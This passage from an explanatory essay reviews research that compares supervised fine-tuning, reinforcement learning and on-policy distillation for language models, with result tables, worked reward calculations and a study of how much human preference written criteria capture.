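*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by changing the rules after training. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the numbers on four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model navigated a city using compass directions during training, then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

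The researchers fine-tuned a model from Meta, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, so that it answered in a usable format, then gave it either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A checking program scored its answers, and the model could revise them. The table shows performance under the new rules, as the share of card games solved or of navigation steps chosen correctly:

| Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
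|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning almost destroyed the model's ability to navigate under the new rule. Reinforcement learning helped on every task, but in the card game it added only three or four points to a low score. The experiment therefore supports the claim that narrow fine-tuning does damage more strongly than the claim that reinforcement learning teaches general rules.

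Both methods trained the model on a single rule, so lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning pushes a model toward the exact words of the demonstrations, in which a king is always worth 10. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, which probably interferes less with its ability to follow instructions.

More varied demonstrations seem to fix much of the problem. Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that models trained on a fixed set of instructions kept following them when the instructions changed. When the training data included varied instructions and written reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on new instructions and on harder problems, such as larger boards in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. This fits the prediction that a model trained to imitate demonstrations learns what matters only to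 the extent that the demonstrations vary.

### Learning to reason without demonstrated solutions

To test how far reinforcement learning could go without fine-tuning, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a model that had learned to predict text (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek prompted the resulting model, R1-Zero, to write out its reasoning and then an answer, but included no examples of good reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek set the rewards with simple rules, comparing the final answer with the correct one, running the model's code, and checking the format.

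The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares them with one another. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, its grade is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a grade of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, the model has no difference between them to learn from, so like the espresso robot, it has to succeed sometimes before practice can help.

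*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. During training, the model began to check its work, writing things like "Wait, let me reconsider."

So a model can become much better at reasoning without anyone demonstrating solutions to its practice problems. But R1-Zero, unlike AlphaGo Zero, started from a model that had already learned from a large amount of text, which must have included people explaining and correcting themselves. That base model could already solve some competition problems. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits the model had copied from people rather than created them. Outsiders would need to know what was in that text to find out.

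R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The company also fine-tuned small models on reasoning from R1. Like the robot model π0.7, these small models learned from demonstrations that came from another model's practice. They did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

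### Giving imitation as much data as practice

Reinforcement learning often uses more data than the fine-tuning it is compared with. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on 12 kinds of reasoning outside math. Reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts per problem, raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem improved math scores about as much but led to lower scores than reinforcement learning on the other tasks.

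Hou and colleagues then fine-tuned on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, which closed most of the gap. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, fine-tuning matched or outperformed reinforcement learning. They suggest that wrong attempts still contain useful steps. They also found that larger training sets included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and that models trained on them used these methods more often on new tasks.

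The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can pass on the benefits of practice, but it doesn't show that practice is unnecessary. Answer format may also explain some of the original gap, since several models fine-tuned on smaller sets scored about 1% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 10%.

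A method between the two uses ordinary demonstrations but scores the model's own guesses. In *One-Token Rollout*, Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model guess each token of a written solution 256 times and rewarded the guesses that matched. After training on 5,000 solutions, five models averaged between 1.2 and 8.6 percentage points higher on math than with ordinary fine-tuning. But training returned to the written solution after each guess, so the model got no training on what would have followed a wrong guess.

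### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation lets the student model write the whole answer and uses a teacher model to grade it:

1. The student receives a problem and writes a complete response.
2. For each token in the response, the teacher receives the problem and everything the student had written up to that point, and computes how likely it would have been to write that token itself.
3. The token's grade compares the teacher's probability with the student's.
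4. Training makes tokens with positive grades more likely and tokens with negative grades less likely.
5. The student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

If $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ the student's token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ its earlier tokens, the grade is

$$r_t=\ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2, the grade is about +1.1 when the teacher gives it 0.6 and about −3 when the teacher gives it 0.01. The student gets a grade for every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checked answers gives one grade for the whole response. As in DAgger, the learner's own mistakes determine which situations it trains on.

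Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, compared this with learning from demonstrations. Their models carried out tasks such as online shopping, one action at a time. Teacher and student started as the same model, but the teacher also received written advice about strategies and common failures. The researchers varied who had taken the earlier actions in a task and who wrote the current one. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B:

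| Earlier actions | Current action | Questions using tools | Office work | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

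The version in which the teacher did everything is close to ordinary fine-tuning, except that the student learned the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the token the teacher chose. This version did better than full on-policy distillation, in which the student did everything. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best arrangement let the student get into a situation and then had the teacher write the whole next action, which is even closer to DAgger.

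Gao and colleagues found an uncorrected mistake in 83% to 85% of the situations the student created, but in only 14% to 19% of those the teacher created. The student's situations therefore gave the teacher many more chances to show how to recover. Models trained this way also recovered best when the researchers started them partway through a failing attempt. But when the teacher had to finish an action the student had half written, its continuation was appropriate only 56% of the time, compared with 80% when it wrote the whole action.

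### When the teacher can't help

A teacher also becomes less reliable as the student's answer gets longer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a small model started solving competition problems and a much larger one finished. The longer the small model's part, the less often the larger one reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. When a teacher gives many tokens similar probabilities, its grades hardly distinguish good tokens from bad. In training, the student's results improved as the limit on answer length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, leveled off around 16,000 and were clearly worse at 39,000.

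Anyone would find it harder to finish a solution that has already gone wrong, and *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline when the student's attempt was failing. The teacher in the experiment by Liu, Lou and colleagues stayed much more confident when it continued its own text, so length alone doesn't explain the problem. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a student trained only on problems it was failing came to resemble its teacher more closely while its accuracy on new problems fell. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) proposes giving the teacher practice at finishing students' attempts before it starts to teach. Human experts who seldom see beginners' work might benefit from similar practice.

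A student model can improve for reasons other than resembling its teacher. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) graded only the one or two tokens in each response on which teacher and student disagreed most. In most cases the student did at least as well as one with every token graded, and sometimes it ended up less like its teacher.

A weak teacher can make a strong student worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a student that scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME and a smaller teacher that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Standard on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%. The researchers then graded each token by how much reinforcement learning had changed the teacher's probability of writing it, and the student scored 63.1%.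 The student had learned from what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher without copying its other limitations.

A student model may learn less from a good teacher than its scores on familiar problems suggest. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) found that students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the kind of math they had trained on, but scored 2% to 16% below their own pre-training level on harder math. This happened even when the teacher was a larger model that did better on the harder problems. The losses disappeared when the researchers combined a more capable teacher with broader training data, so a narrow set of problems seems to have been part of the cause.

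### Judgment without an answer key

R1-Zero could practice because a program could check its answers, but no program can check whether a story is gripping or a paper deserves a prize. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of this kind of judgment people can put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields, including accepted papers, prize-winning stories and jokes that readers had voted for. For each of 42 tasks, they built three ways of predicting which texts people preferred:

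- **Verifiable:** programs checked features of the text, such as whether a change to some software made its tests pass.
- **Articulable:** a language model also applied written criteria, such as whether every step in a proof follows from the last.
- **Full:** a language model trained directly on the texts and people's judgments, with the criteria scores as extra input.

They scored each method by how often it ranked a preferred text above one that people had passed over, where guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable judgment that criteria can capture is then

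$$\frac{\text{score with criteria}-0.5}{\text{score of full model}-0.5}$$

For readers' votes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria achieved 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's gain, which left 43% for direct training to recover.

Overall, programs and criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable judgment in coding, math, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Programs alone captured 13% to 80%, depending on the field. Direct training recovered the rest, as much as 26% for some math tasks and 28% for some coding tasks. When the full model and the criteria disagreed about which of several papers would be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria.

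Spangher and colleagues avoid calling this remainder tacit knowledge. They searched for more criteria, improved the wording and tried more capable models as judges, but the remainder persisted. They also tried to control for factors such as topic, length and timing. The remainder tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment, as Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge would suggest, but the relationship was moderate and based on 28 tasks.

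Two people who examined texts with a large remainder often found clear writing, a surprise or a new idea, all of which can be named. The criterion "Is it new?" is easy to write down, but a judge has to know what others in the field have written to apply it, and the full model had trained on thousands of examples. Some of the remainder may therefore be background knowledge needed to apply the criteria, rather than something that can't be put into words.

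Either way, the full model learned judgment that the criteria did not capture. But it did so by ranking finished work, and the ability to recognize a good story may not carry over to writing one.

Another approach is to help experts say more. Zou and Xu propose that experts talk with a questioner who reasons well but lacks their experience. The conversation has no preset categories or length limits, and the questioner asks how the expert's judgment would change if the facts were different. They estimate that an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 pieces of reasoning for training a model, and they argue that talking preserves the expert's false starts. This is worth trying because exploratory reasoning helped the models of Ren and colleagues most. But Zou and Xu compared only the texts, so it is unknown whether a model would learn more from the conversations than from what the expert wrote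 alone.
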